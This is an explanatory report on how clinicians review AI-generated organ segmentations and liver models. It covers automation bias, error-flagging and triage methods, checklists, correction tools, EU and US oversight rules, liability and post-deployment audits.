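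software's error < σ × √((2 − a) / a)

If 70% of the starting border's error remains after review (a = 0.7), the automated border reduces reviewers' typical error only when it is off by less than about 1.4 times σ, the scatter of the borders they draw unaided. For a scatter of 2 mm, that limit is 2.7 mm. A starting border 1 mm off would reduce the typical error from 2 mm to 0.9 mm, while one 5 mm off would increase it to about 3.5 mm.

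A program can be well within this limit on most of an organ and far outside it in one place, so the same habit that improves the outline at the back of the liver can leave a vein missing beside the tumour. The errors that different reviewers make on their own partly cancel out over many patients, but if a program always draws the lower end of the prostate too short, reviewers who anchor on its outline will repeat some of that error in every patient.

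### Changing the order of work

If seeing the software's answer first causes the problem, a hospital could change when or how reviewers see it, but little direct evidence shows whether this works. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, notes that few experiments on automation bias and anchoring have focused on medical experts. Neither the prostate study nor the bladder study compared ordinary editing with a different order of work.

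Reviewers could outline the structure before seeing the software's version. The prostate study indirectly supports this, because both oncologists' manual targets were closer to the consensus than their edited ones. But they never saw the program's outline after drawing their own, so the study doesn't show how they would have used it. The students in Baltay and colleagues' experiment did answer first, but on the 27 clearer X-rays they still abandoned 40 correct answers after seeing the program's answer. No group saw the program's answer from the start, so the experiment can't show whether answering first prevented some errors.

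Drawing everything first would also use up the time that automation saves. It would be quicker to draw only a few slices in the places that matter most. Casati and colleagues' oncologists took 4 minutes to outline a rectum on about 40 slices and nearly 19 minutes for the pelvic lymph nodes. At those rates, five slices would take half a minute for the rectum and a little over two minutes for the nodes, which is somewhat more than a third of the time that editing saved. For the liver model, a technologist could mark where each vein near the tumour goes out of view before switching on the labels, then check any place where a label stops short of a mark.

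Software could also show reviewers two candidate outlines at once. Physicians in the bladder study saw only one starting outline at a time, so the study did not test this. Seeing both would have alerted them to a disagreement of more than 5 mm in every place the researchers tested. It might also have tempted them to choose a border between the two, even when both were wrong in the same direction. Two programs trained on similar patients may also miss the same vein, and their agreement would then falsely reassure reviewers. A fair trial would randomly assign reviewers to see one outline or two and measure the remaining error against an independent reference.

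Blinded spot checks have better support, though mainly as a way to measure the problem. For a small sample of patients, someone outlines the scan without seeing the software's version or the approved one. A colleague then compares this outline with the approved one without knowing which is which. Abdulkadir and colleagues did something close to this with their 20 patients, which let them judge whether the planners' new habits had made the outlines less accurate. The comparison needs to be blinded because a grader who knows the sources, like the one in the bleeding study, may be too ready to blame the software.

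Spot checks protect patients outside the sample only if they change how reviewers work. In Doolan's poster *Detecting Automation Bias*, one radiographer began to edit more after seeing findings from such checks (see "Responsibility for approval and monitoring in use" for longer audits). More editing is an improvement only if the outlines become more accurate, so a hospital that gives its reviewers such feedback should repeat the blinded comparison afterwards.

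## Directing the reviewer to likely errors

A thorough check of one liver model can take nearly half an hour, most of it spent on slices that are labelled correctly. Software can try to predict which models, or which parts of a model, are faulty, so that the reviewer can check those first. It must do this without a reference standard, because nobody makes one for an ordinary patient.

### Estimating quality without a reference standard

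One method looks for disagreement. If several independently trained programs segment the same scan and one leaves out a vein that the others include, someone should look at that vein. A cheaper version runs a single program several times on altered copies of the scan. Hart, Yahya and Eldaly (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Handshake*, did this for gliomas, a group of brain tumours. Their program segments each MRI scan four times, once as recorded and once mirrored in each of three directions. The software flips the results back, averages the four probabilities for each label at every voxel, and calculates the entropy:

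uncertainty = −sum of (p × ln p) over all labels

where p is the average probability of a label. With two labels, tumour and background, a voxel with a tumour probability of 0.5 has the highest possible uncertainty, 0.69. At a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, the uncertainty is only 0.06. An uncertainty map shows these values as an image, usually with bright bands along blurred borders.

Disagreement between programs can also be used to judge a whole segmentation. In *Eliminating Physician Dependency Bottlenecks in Automated Segmentation Quality Assurance*, Jockisch, Bramlet and Sedighi used one program's output in place of a reference segmentation and measured how far another program's output differed from it in overlap, surface distance and volume. They trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether a physician would pass the segmentation. Physicians had passed only 52.7 per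 cent of 402 segmentations, although the Dice scores had suggested that about 90 per cent were usable. The classifier was right up to 82 per cent of the time, which is much better than passing everything, but the conference abstract doesn't give the share of bad segmentations that the classifier passed.

A second method trains a network on scans paired with faulty and correct outlines. The trained network then needs only a scan and an outline to predict the Dice score or mark likely errors. *SegQC* (2024) describes a network that gives every voxel a probability of being wrong, which the software uses to estimate the quality of the outline in each slice and in the whole scan. In tests on fetal scans, it found 77 per cent of the error regions in outlines of the body and 74 per cent in outlines of the brain. Of the regions it marked, 48 per cent in the body and 55 per cent in the brain were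 real errors. A reviewer who checked only the marked regions would therefore miss about a quarter of the error regions.

The third method compares an outline with what the software has learned about normal shapes. Marcianò, Chaptoukaev and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Quality Control of Medical Image Segmentations across Organs*, do this in four steps:

1. One network learns to compress correct outlines of an organ into a short code and rebuild them from it.
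2. The team damages correct outlines by shrinking them, swelling them, cutting holes or adding stray blobs. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in small steps, learns to restore them. It also receives the scan slice and the slice's position in the body.
3. For a new patient, the software takes the scan and the program's outline and generates the outline it would expect.
4. It calculates Dice and HD95 between the program's outline and the expected one.

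Across 12 datasets, the estimated Dice scores had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true scores and were off by 0.12 on average, so an outline with a true Dice of 0.90 might get an estimate of 0.78. HD95 estimates were off by 9.5 mm, which is more than the distance between the tumour and the lost vein in the liver example.

The correlation is high partly because the test used artificially damaged outlines with Dice scores from 0.05 to 0.95. Suppose the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 in the test but only 0.05 in a clinic where most outlines are good. If the method's random errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.3. Marcianò and colleagues left out tumours and blood vessels because their shapes vary too much, so the method wasn't designed to detect errors such as a missing vein.

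General-purpose AI models that can read images could also flag likely errors. *Beyond Pixel Agreement* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four of them could correctly accept or reject outlines shown on single slices. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with clinical experts on 78 per cent of 96 images. The published scores imply that it either accepted 13 of 38 unusable outlines and rejected 8 of 58 usable ones, or accepted 8 of 58 unusable outlines and rejected 13 of 38 usable ones. The paper doesn't make clear which. Newer models may do better, but no model can spot a missing slice from an image of another slice.

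### A triage calculation

In triage, a filter decides which cases a person reviews. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are faulty, and the filter has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. It flags 40 of the faulty models and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so a person reviews 135 models. The other 865, including ten faulty ones, pass without human review. At ten minutes per review, triage cuts review time from 167 hours to 22.5.

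Moving the threshold trades missed faults against time. The table shows how a stricter and a more lenient setting might compare.

| Filter setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases reviewed | Faults skipped | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 96% | 70% | 333 | 2 | 111 |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 135 | 10 | 144 |
| Lenient | 60% | 96% | 68 | 20 | 155 |

Going from a strict to a lenient filter saves another 44 hours and lets 18 more faulty models through. Accuracy alone would not show this trade-off. Because 95 per cent of the models are correct, a filter that flagged none would be 95 per cent accurate.

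Not all of the ten skipped faults are extra harm, because full review also leaves some models faulty. In "What makes a checkpoint work", review repairs 72 per cent of faulty cases (s) and damages 1 per cent of correct ones (h). At those rates, reviewing all 1,000 models would leave 14 faulty models unrepaired and damage nine or ten correct ones, for a total of about 23 or 24 faulty models. Triage at the middle setting would leave about 22.

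Triage comes out slightly ahead because it keeps the reviewer away from 855 correct models. In general, it leaves fewer faulty cases than full review when

faulty cases skipped × s < correct cases skipped × h

In the example, the left side is 7.2 and the right side is about 8.6. If h were 0.1 per cent, the right side would be 0.9, and full review would leave 15 faulty models while triage would leave 21. A hospital that hasn't measured h can't tell which method would leave fewer faulty models.

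Triage might also help reviewers concentrate. Nearly a third of the flagged models are faulty, compared with one in twenty overall, and people are less likely to miss a fault when faults are more common.

### When the program is confidently wrong

An uncertainty map shows where the program's predictions were uncertain, so it can miss errors made with high confidence. In the liver example, the program might give the faded vein a probability of 1 per cent on every pass. The uncertainty there would be 0.06, as low as in ordinary liver, and the map would give a reviewer no reason to check the vein.

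A separate filter can miss the same faults as the program it checks. If both learned from scans in which thin veins rarely showed, both may treat a faded vein as liver. The filter's sensitivity therefore depends on the mix of faults. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of the faults the program makes with low confidence and 20 per cent of those it makes with high confidence. In a test where a fifth of the faults are high-confidence, its sensitivity is 80 per cent. At a hospital where half are high-confidence, its sensitivity falls to about 58 per cent, and it misses 21 of the 50 faulty models instead of ten.

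Hart and colleagues' glioma system sends the clinician the areas it rates most likely to be wrong. These areas are capped at between 5 and 25 per cent of the tumour's volume, with a higher cap for more irregular tumours. If the predicted tumour is implausibly small or in more than four large pieces, the system sends the whole scan for manual outlining. It did this for 36 of 362 patients from a Texas hospital whose scans were not used in training.

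The test used a script, called a "Human Oracle", instead of a clinician. The script replaced every voxel in the flagged areas with the correct label. These corrections raised the average Dice for the whole tumour from 0.891 to 0.914 and reduced the mean HD95 from 5.8 to 4.8 mm. The median area flagged was 11.3 per cent of the tumour's true volume.

Because the script made no mistakes, any remaining error must lie outside the areas it received. About four-fifths of the original shortfall in Dice remained for the whole tumour, and about nine-tenths for the tumour core, where Dice rose only from 0.286 to 0.356. The largest HD95, 109 mm, didn't change. Hart and colleagues attribute it to a solid mass that the program had confidently drawn in the healthy half of the brain. The mass passed the structural test because it was large enough and in one piece. They propose comparing the two halves of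 the brain or checking the tumour's position against an atlas, but they haven't tested either.

The system also makes some changes without a reviewer's approval. It deletes any predicted tumour core that doesn't touch predicted swelling, on the assumption that the core is an artefact. When the team tested the parts of the system separately on 50 patients, this rule accounted for most of the average improvement. But if the program missed the swelling around a real tumour core, the rule would delete the core, much as the clean-up filter deleted the far end of the liver vein.

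The choice of uncertainty method also matters. A different method, which estimates uncertainty in a single pass, brought Dice to 0.99 on familiar scans after the same perfect corrections. But on the outside hospital's scans, it marked empty background as probable tumour, and the team abandoned it.

### Suggesting the correction as well

*MISeg-Agent* (An, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes corrections as well as marking suspect regions. A network takes the CT and the current segmentation and marks tissue that seems to be missing or wrongly included. The software places a point in each marked region and passes it to nnInteractive, a program that uses such points to redraw a segmentation in 3D. The software tests each point separately and screens out those that give implausible results. The user chooses which of the remaining points to apply, previews the combined result,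 and accepts or rejects it. The network checks for errors again after each accepted change.

The screening and the user's approval were both important. The starting segmentations of 120 CT scans had an average Dice of 0.927. When the software applied the suggested points without the user's approval, the average fell to 0.701 with all the points and to 0.892 with only the screened ones.

Three people then used the full system on all 120 scans: a postdoctoral researcher, a doctoral student and an undergraduate with little experience of medical images. An and colleagues don't describe any of them as a clinician. In a comparison with the same starting segmentations and number of points, users either had the system's help or found the errors and placed the points themselves. The average Dice was 0.938 with help and 0.898 without. If the starting average was again about 0.927, unaided correction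 made the segmentations worse.

The process seems to have improved most segmentations slightly but ruined a few, which is the kind of damage h is meant to count. The averages hide this. In the main test, the final Dice averaged 0.943, but its standard deviation was 0.144, up from 0.040 for the starting segmentations. Dice can't exceed 1, so at least one segmentation must have ended up below 0.6 to produce so wide a spread. A few scores near zero would explain it.

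Users spent an average of 35 seconds on each scan and confirmed that they had reviewed about 2 per cent of the slices. The result depended heavily on the network pointing to the right places. The best version's markings overlapped the real errors with an average Dice score of 0.65. An and colleagues found that the network became less reliable as the segmentation improved and the remaining errors got smaller. They also warn that the screening relies on the same network, so it may accept a point placed because of a wrong diagnosis.

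Neither this study nor the glioma study measured what clinicians miss in areas the software leaves unmarked. A fair test would insert errors both inside and outside the marked regions and compare clinicians who see the marks with others who don't.

### Checklists and rule checks

A checklist directs the reviewer to errors that are likely in general, rather than errors predicted for a particular patient. *Development and validation of a checklist* tested checklists on radiotherapy plans generated automatically by the Radiation Planning Assistant. In the first part, eight physicists each reviewed ten plans in their usual way and, after a two-week break, ten more with a checklist. Five plans in each set contained deliberate errors, such as treating the wrong side or covering the target incorrectly. In the second part, 14 trainee physicists (residents) were randomly assigned to work with or without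 a shorter checklist, and each reviewed ten plans, again including five faulty ones.

| Reviewers | Checklist | Errors found without it | Errors found with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 physicists | 90 items | 27 of 40 (68%) | 35 of 40 (88%) | 0.02 |
| 14 residents | 18 items | 21 of 40 (53%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 0.08 |

The gain was similar in both parts of the study, but neither part is conclusive. In the first, all the physicists used the checklist in their second session, when they had practice with the plans, which may explain some of the gain. The second part avoided this problem by assigning residents at random, but dropouts from the checklist group left six residents with the checklist and eight without. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the average reported for the group without a checklist (2.9 errors found per person) doesn't match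 the total of 21 errors, which gives 2.6 for eight residents.

The seeded errors also came from the risk analysis that Nealon and colleagues used to write the checklist. The results therefore show that a checklist helps with the kinds of error its writers foresaw. It may not help with other kinds, and may even draw attention away from them.

A checklist also couldn't replace knowledge of anatomy. When the dose coverage of a target didn't match the prescription, none of the residents noticed without the checklist and only one in six did with it. The physicists' detection rate rose from 50 to 100 per cent with the checklist. Participants reported that it didn't lengthen their reviews, most of which took under half an hour.

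Software can take over the checklist items that only require comparing values. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (Semeniuk and Wroe, 2026) describes a program that checks more than 50 items in about ten seconds, including the dose, the beam settings and whether the contours have gaps. The program found at least one error in 48.6 per cent of 463 plans that were ready for a physicist's review. It also found errors in 37.1 per cent of a separate batch of 159 plans that physicists had already checked.

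Most of the errors were minor. Often the schedule listed a different type of positioning image from the one prescribed. When the developers added a rule for this in October 2024, the share of plans with errors rose from about 25 to 55 per cent, so the rate depends heavily on which rules the program contains. The two batches also contained different plans, so the difference between 48.6 and 37.1 is not the physicists' catch rate. Semeniuk and Wroe report that physicists caught many of the severe errors, such as a wrong dose, but that the faults they missed included gaps in contours.

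Rules are good for finding gaps. A program could have found the deleted slices that physicists missed in the 2023 hazard tests by counting slices. For liver models, a rule could flag any vein label that stops abruptly while it is still 4 mm wide, but it would have to run before smoothing rounds off the blunt end. Semeniuk and Wroe's program leaves contour quality, image registration and the choice of the correct scan to a person, because these require more than comparing stored values.

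### Brush or pencil

Once the reviewer finds an error, the correction tool affects how long the repair takes and what else changes. With a manual brush, the reviewer paints or erases on one slice at a time. Interactive tools let the reviewer make a short stroke in the missing or wrongly included area, and a network then redraws the outline on that slice and its neighbours.

Mody (2026), in *Automated quality assurance of deep learning contours in head-and-neck radiotherapy*, compared two tools for correcting automated outlines of tumours from six patients. Four radiation oncologists and seven people without contouring expertise used both tools, at least a week apart. The oncologists were 16 to 97 per cent faster with the interactive "AI pencil" than with the other tool, saving between half a minute and 13 minutes per patient. The non-experts, who could see the correct outline while they worked,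 were 5 to 78 per cent faster.

The pencil helped the oncologists least with the patient whose automated outline was already good, where it saved 16 to 42 per cent. The first strokes made this outline worse, and the users then had to restore its original quality. A brush changes only what the reviewer paints, so it may be the safer tool for a small repair such as reconnecting one vein.

The study can't show which tool gave the oncologists more accurate results, because it used each oncologist's own final outline as the reference. Different oncologists using the same tool agreed more closely (average Dice 0.89 for the brush and 0.90 for the pencil) than the same oncologist outlining the same tumour with each tool (about 0.81). Some of this difference may be ordinary variation from one week to the next, but it suggests that the tool influenced where they placed the border.

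*Multi-Metric Clinical Validation of an Auto-Contour Refinement Tool in Head-and-Neck Radiotherapy* (Scharn, 2026) tested the same pencil with six non-experts who tried to match a visible reference. The pencil gave a larger initial improvement than the brush (27.4 against 6.4 per cent), but later strokes had mixed effects. Problems often occurred near dental implants, in complicated anatomy and at the ends of the tumour. Automated outlines tend to fail in the same places, so people would still need the brush for some of the hardest repairs.

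### Does every case need inspection?

Temple and Rowbottom's head and neck program failed badly in only about 1 per cent of outlines, and they suggest that inspecting every outline may soon become unnecessary. There is a reasonable case for this, because people miss many of the faults they are meant to find, and the triage calculation shows that reviewing good models can do more harm than skipping a few bad ones. In Oviedo and colleagues' pancreas study, revising only the outlines flagged as uncertain brought 99 per cent above the lowest human score.

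However, the calculation treated all faults as equally serious. If a faulty model that slips through is ten times as serious as one that review damages, the filter in the example would need a sensitivity of about 98 per cent to do better than full review. None of the filters described here has shown a sensitivity close to that. *SegQC* missed about a quarter of error regions, and the best general-purpose model let through between a seventh and a third of unusable outlines. The results from artificially damaged organs provide little evidence of how well filters would work on vessels and tumours, which matter most in many operations.

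Proving that the filter has a sensitivity of 98 per cent would also take many cases, because it would have to catch about 150 faulty ones in a row. If 5 per cent of cases are faulty, people would have to inspect about 3,000 in full to find that many, and they would overlook some of the faults.

Skipping inspection is easiest to justify for large, regular organs where small errors hardly matter, such as a femoral head far from the radiation target, and hardest to justify for a vein beside a tumour. A hospital could let a filter decide how closely someone checks the outer surface of the liver, but still have a person trace every vessel near the planned cut on the original slices, regardless of the filter's result.

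## Responsibility for approval and monitoring in use

If a technologist approves the liver model with the missing vein and the surgeon relies on it, several parties contributed to the mistake. The software company wrote the program and designed the screen, and the hospital decided how many models the technologist should check in a day. The technologist approved the model, and the surgeon may not have opened the original slices. Laws and professional guidance assign some duties to each of them. The hospital also has to measure how well its reviewers work, because an approval on every case doesn't prove that anyone looked closely.

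### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act sets human oversight requirements for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It mainly addresses the provider, usually the company that makes the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with a level of oversight that suits the system's risks and how independently it acts. The provider can build safeguards into the software, specify safeguards for the hospital to put in place, or do both.

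Article 14 also lists what the system must enable its overseers to do. The right-hand column is an interpretation for the liver model, since the Act gives no medical examples.

| The overseer must be able to | For a liver model, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | Instructions that give the rate of missed vessels, and outlines laid over the original slices |
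| Stay aware of automation bias | Training on models that look plausible but are faulty |
| Interpret the output correctly | A warning that an uncertainty map can miss confident errors |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Editing tools, and a way to send the case back |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | A hold that keeps an unapproved model out of the operating room |

These duties concern what a reviewer is able to do, and the article does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must find. A company could arguably meet all of these duties even if reviewers using its software miss a quarter of the errors. Being aware of automation bias may not help reviewers much either, since the physicians in the bladder study noticed wrong borders and still corrected them too little.

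Under Article 26, a hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. For a liver model, this would include checking that the slice thickness is suitable. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to review, but the Act doesn't specify a review time.

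### When the duties will bind medical devices

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these and the other high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Its recitals, which explain its changes, mention no change to human oversight itself.

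Legislators had debated whether medical devices should follow only their own sector's rules. The law firm analysis *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, by Taylor Wessing, explains that they made this change for machinery but not for medical devices, which therefore stay in the high-risk group. A device belongs to this group if an independent body must assess it before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

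The Omnibus could still weaken Article 14 for some devices. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and in those cases it may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. That range includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so the Commission can't use this power to remove a hospital's duty to appoint competent reviewers.

A system that reaches the market before August 2028 generally comes under the new requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The relevant date is when the company first sold that type and model, so Article 14 would not apply to an unchanged 2027 program that a hospital installed in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which may matter to public hospitals if they count as public authorities.

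The medical device rules may change too. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Commission proposed lowering the risk class of some software, and that the proposal was still before the Parliament and the Council. Software that no longer needed an independent assessment would leave the high-risk group. The Commission also proposed moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act where sector rules take over, as the Omnibus has since done for machinery. If legislators agreed, Article 14 would not apply directly to medical devices.

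Hospitals and suppliers already have a weaker duty to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. Under the Omnibus's new wording, they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### US requirements

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 14, and the requirements depend on the type of device. The federal regulation for coronary flow simulation software such as Heartflow's, 21 CFR 870.1415, is unusually specific. It requires manufacturers to state how they control the quality of incoming images and what share of images they rejected in their clinical data. The rejection rate matters because a product can look more accurate if the company leaves out difficult scans (see "Checking the scan and the instructions").

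The manufacturer must also show that users can measure accurately with the interface, especially where their settings affect the result. The label must list the anatomical and imaging factors that could distort a measurement. If accurate analysis depends heavily on human input, the label must describe the procedure in detail. However, the regulation sets no maximum rejection rate and doesn't require the manufacturer to state how many of the software's errors operators catch.

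Software that segments other organs usually belongs to a broader class, medical image management and processing (21 CFR 892.2050). The special controls for this class cover technical standards for images and displays, but not rejected scans or operators. The FDA can still ask a company for evidence on either during its review, but a hospital buying software that segments the liver can't assume this evidence exists.

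The FDA's general advice on AI goes further than these rules, though it is not binding. In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published ten guiding principles, one of which is that developers should focus on how well the human and the AI perform together instead of testing the model alone. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that companies describe how users interact with the output and plan how to monitor performance after release.

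### What the professional bodies recommend

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) makes the healthcare professional who approves an outline "ultimately responsible" for its use. That person is usually an oncologist, but a department can delegate the task to a radiographer or a planning specialist. In their 2025 recommendations, Chupetlovska and colleagues also expect people from several professions to segment images and want experts to validate AI output. They don't say who is responsible for the result, perhaps because the recommendations cover research as well as patient care.

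On training, the British guidance treats drawing and reviewing as separate skills and says reviewers should have both. It suggests that experienced staff keep drawing some cases by hand and that new reviewers practise on a collection of the program's local failures. Chupetlovska and colleagues recommend practice cases, feedback and checks of beginners' work by experienced colleagues. They also warn that a radiologist's experience does not guarantee a good segmentation.

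Both documents warn about automation bias. Chupetlovska and colleagues see the greatest risk where workloads are high, time is short and the radiologist is inexperienced. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends protected review time, checklists and a fixed order of checking that begins with the structures that matter most for the dose. It also suggests that staff rename each outline after reviewing it, though a new name does not prove that the outline was reviewed.

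Under the British guidance, departments should test a program on at least 20 local cases per clinical protocol before using it. Even if none of the 20 fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent. Because such tests can miss rare failures, the guidance requires a person to look at every patient's outlines.

The European recommendations cover the kind of segmentation that surgical models need, but they give little detail about approval. A hospital's 3D lab would probably do better to adapt the British rules and add its own checks of the mesh, alignment and measurements.

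### Who answers for a fault that was hard to see?

Suppose a label instructs clinicians to verify the model before use, but the viewer shows only the finished surface and the hospital allows three minutes per case. The technologist approves a model that omits a vein, and the surgeon cuts through that vein. The question is then who was at fault.

The manufacturer can argue that no segmentation program is perfect and that it never claimed its own was. It can also point out that the hospital chose the scan settings and the staff, and that only the hospital had the patient's history and earlier scans. The manufacturer had told clinicians to check the model and can't control whether they do. If it were held responsible for every fault a clinician accepted, it might withdraw software that helps far more patients than it harms.

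The clinician can reply that an instruction to verify is useless without the means to verify. The company decided what the screen would show, and it could have known from published studies that people overlook plausible errors. In the 2023 hazard tests, all three physicists in the final round missed ten deleted slices in a PDF that the developers had chosen. With a real patient, the Royal College of Radiologists' principle would have made the approver responsible, although another physicist would probably have missed the gap too.

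EU law gives the clinician some support. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to control risks in a fixed order: safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and finally warnings and training. Manufacturers must also reduce the risk of mistakes caused by the design of the interface. A manufacturer that relied on a warning when it could easily have shown the outline over the slices is therefore in a weak position.

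The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect injures a patient, the company owes the patient the same compensation even if someone else's mistake contributed, though it may be able to recover some of the money from that person or hospital. The patient still has to prove that the software was defective, and a single missed vein may not be enough to show this.

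There is a good argument for making one named person responsible for each approval, since otherwise everyone may assume that somebody else has checked. But naming a reviewer doesn't help them see a vein that is hidden on the screen. When a fault is missed, it seems fairer to ask whether a competent reviewer with the same screen and the same amount of time would normally have found it. The individual bears some responsibility if most would have, but if most would have missed it, responsibility lies mainly with whoever chose the screen or set the workload.

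Hospitals and companies could agree on part of this responsibility before a purchase. The company would report what share of deliberately inserted errors its reviewers found, and what view and how much time they had. If its reviewers had ten minutes and the hospital allows three, the hospital would take on the extra risk. The Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to protect review time but doesn't specify who is responsible if they don't.

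### Two audits of editing

Once a program is in use, the easiest thing to measure is how much people change its output. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) measured these changes for 1,255 patients over 18 months at Imperial College Healthcare in London. About 40 people edited outlines of healthy organs. A script compared each of the program's outlines with the approved version, using surface Dice with a 3 mm tolerance, and counted the outlines that nobody had changed.

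During the audit, average surface Dice rose from 0.87 to 0.97 and the share of unedited outlines rose from 21.5 to 40 per cent. Three known changes caused part of the increase. The hospital adopted the program's definition of the femoral head and set the software to enlarge the spinal cord outline by 1 mm, and the supplier improved one of the heart outlines after feedback. Without these three structures, surface Dice stayed about the same, but the share of unedited outlines still rose from 24.5 per cent to between 40 and 47 per cent.

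Staff said that local practice had become more uniform and that they had stopped making edits that wouldn't affect treatment. The British guidance also recommends skipping such edits, so the fall in editing could reflect good judgement. Mason and colleagues don't know whether staff chose this consciously or drifted into automation bias, but think it was probably some of both.

The audit was also good at finding unusual cases. In one two-month period, the program had outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus in 5 of 11 patients, and the hospital alerted the supplier. The script also detected airway and heart outlines that people had edited incorrectly. Mason and colleagues report that in every unusual case they investigated, either staff had corrected the program's outline or the problem had no clinical effect.

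But the script compares the approved outline only with the program's, not with an independent reference. If the program outlines only half an oesophagus, surface Dice falls and the case stands out when the reviewer extends the outline, but surface Dice is a perfect 1 when the reviewer accepts it. The most dangerous errors, those the reviewer misses, can therefore get the best score. The audit also didn't analyse reviewers separately or calculate how their edits affected the dose.

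*Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, a poster by Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues, describes a pilot study comparing four radiographers at a cancer centre in Cyprus. The radiographers edited outlines for more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024. They edited 13 of 14 structures less in routine work than the centre had when it first tested the autocontouring program. For the brain, only one of the four still made corrections similar to those in the initial test.

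The team showed the radiographers these findings in July 2024. Over the next ten days, the average surface Dice between one radiographer's approved outlines and the program's fell from 0.95 to 0.66. Doolan and colleagues take this as a sign of less automation bias. The change is large, but nobody compared the new outlines with an independent reference, and the radiographer may have edited more because someone was watching. The ten days may also have included only a few patients.

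The figures from the first test came from an earlier study. If people drew those outlines by hand, the outlines would have differed more from the program's than edited ones do, even if the reviewers were perfectly attentive. Two of the poster's authors work for the company that makes the monitoring software.

### Better software or weaker scrutiny?

Suppose a hospital finds that its reviewers now edit half as many liver models as last year. The table shows two possible reasons, assuming for simplicity that reviewers edit only faulty models and always repair them properly.

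| | Last year | This year, if the software improved | This year, if scrutiny weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty before review | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Faults that reviewers repair | 72% | 72% | 36% |
| Models edited | 14.4% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Faulty after review | 5.6% | 2.8% | 12.8% |

The edit rate is the same in both cases, even though patients are twice as safe as before in one and more than twice as many get a faulty model in the other. Chupetlovska and colleagues suggest suspecting automation bias if Dice scores rise and adjustment time falls while the AI model stays the same. An unchanged AI model rules out a software update as the cause, but not the other innocent causes that the London audit found, such as a change in local practice, so the pattern is a good reason to investigate further.

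An independent review of approved models would best separate the two explanations. Someone who hasn't seen either version would segment a random sample of scans, and a blinded colleague would compare the results. Among 100 approved models, this should reveal about three faulty ones if the software improved and about 13 if scrutiny weakened. The sample has to include models that nobody edited, because those contain the overlooked faults.

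The hospital can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting known errors in the cases they check. If it planted 25, as the OSAIRIS team did on its own scale, reviewers would find about 18 at last year's detection rate and nine if that rate had halved. The hospital should plant the errors in copies of old cases that can't reach a real operation, and someone has to remove the copies afterwards. It should also be careful about judging individuals on the results, because a reviewer who finds seven of ten planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent.

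A hospital can check the software separately by rerunning it on the same set of old scans. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends doing this at least once a year and after any change to the imaging system. If the software scores the same as last year but reviewers edit its output less, the software hasn't improved, and either the patients or the reviewers must have changed.

Review time can identify approvals that were too quick to be thorough. A reviewer who approves a model after 40 seconds can't have looked properly at all 250 slices of a liver scan. A long review is harder to interpret because the reviewer may have been doing something else. Recording which slices appeared on screen would help, though it can't show what the reviewer noticed.

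None of these measurements gives a hospital a target for how much people should edit. In an ESTRO abstract, a Dutch cancer centre measured how much five radiation therapists edited outlines for 195 head and neck patients. All five then judged a selection of the approved outlines without knowing whose they were. Colleagues accepted about 73 per cent of the left parotid outlines from the therapist who edited that gland least, and the same share of the oral cavity outlines from the therapist who edited that structure most. For the highest-rated therapist, the share was 93 to 100 per cent. The study used only three outlines per therapist for each structure, and colleagues may share mistaken habits. Still, a department that only told its staff to edit more could end up with worse outlines.

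### Incident reports and recalls

Hospitals can also learn from harm at other hospitals, but public reports are hard to interpret. In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of AI in surgery and other medical devices, available from Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Reuters found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA, from 2021 to October 2025, about devices on the agency's list of AI products. At least 115 of these reports mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

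| Device | Reported or alleged | Company's position | Established cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruDi, navigation for sinus surgery | At least 10 injuries, most with instruments allegedly shown in the wrong place | No credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury | None, and two lawsuits continue |
| Sonio Detect, prenatal ultrasound | Fetal structures labelled wrongly, with no harm reported | The report indicates no safety issue | None |
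| Medtronic LINQ heart monitors | At least 16 reports of missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, with no injuries reported | Only one rhythm event missed; some reports due to data display | Company's own review only |

The FDA received eight reports about the TruDi system in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, and it has received at least 100 since. Nobody has published the number of operations in each period, so the risk per operation is unknown. The FDA can also receive several reports about one event, and people may report more readily once they know that a device uses AI.

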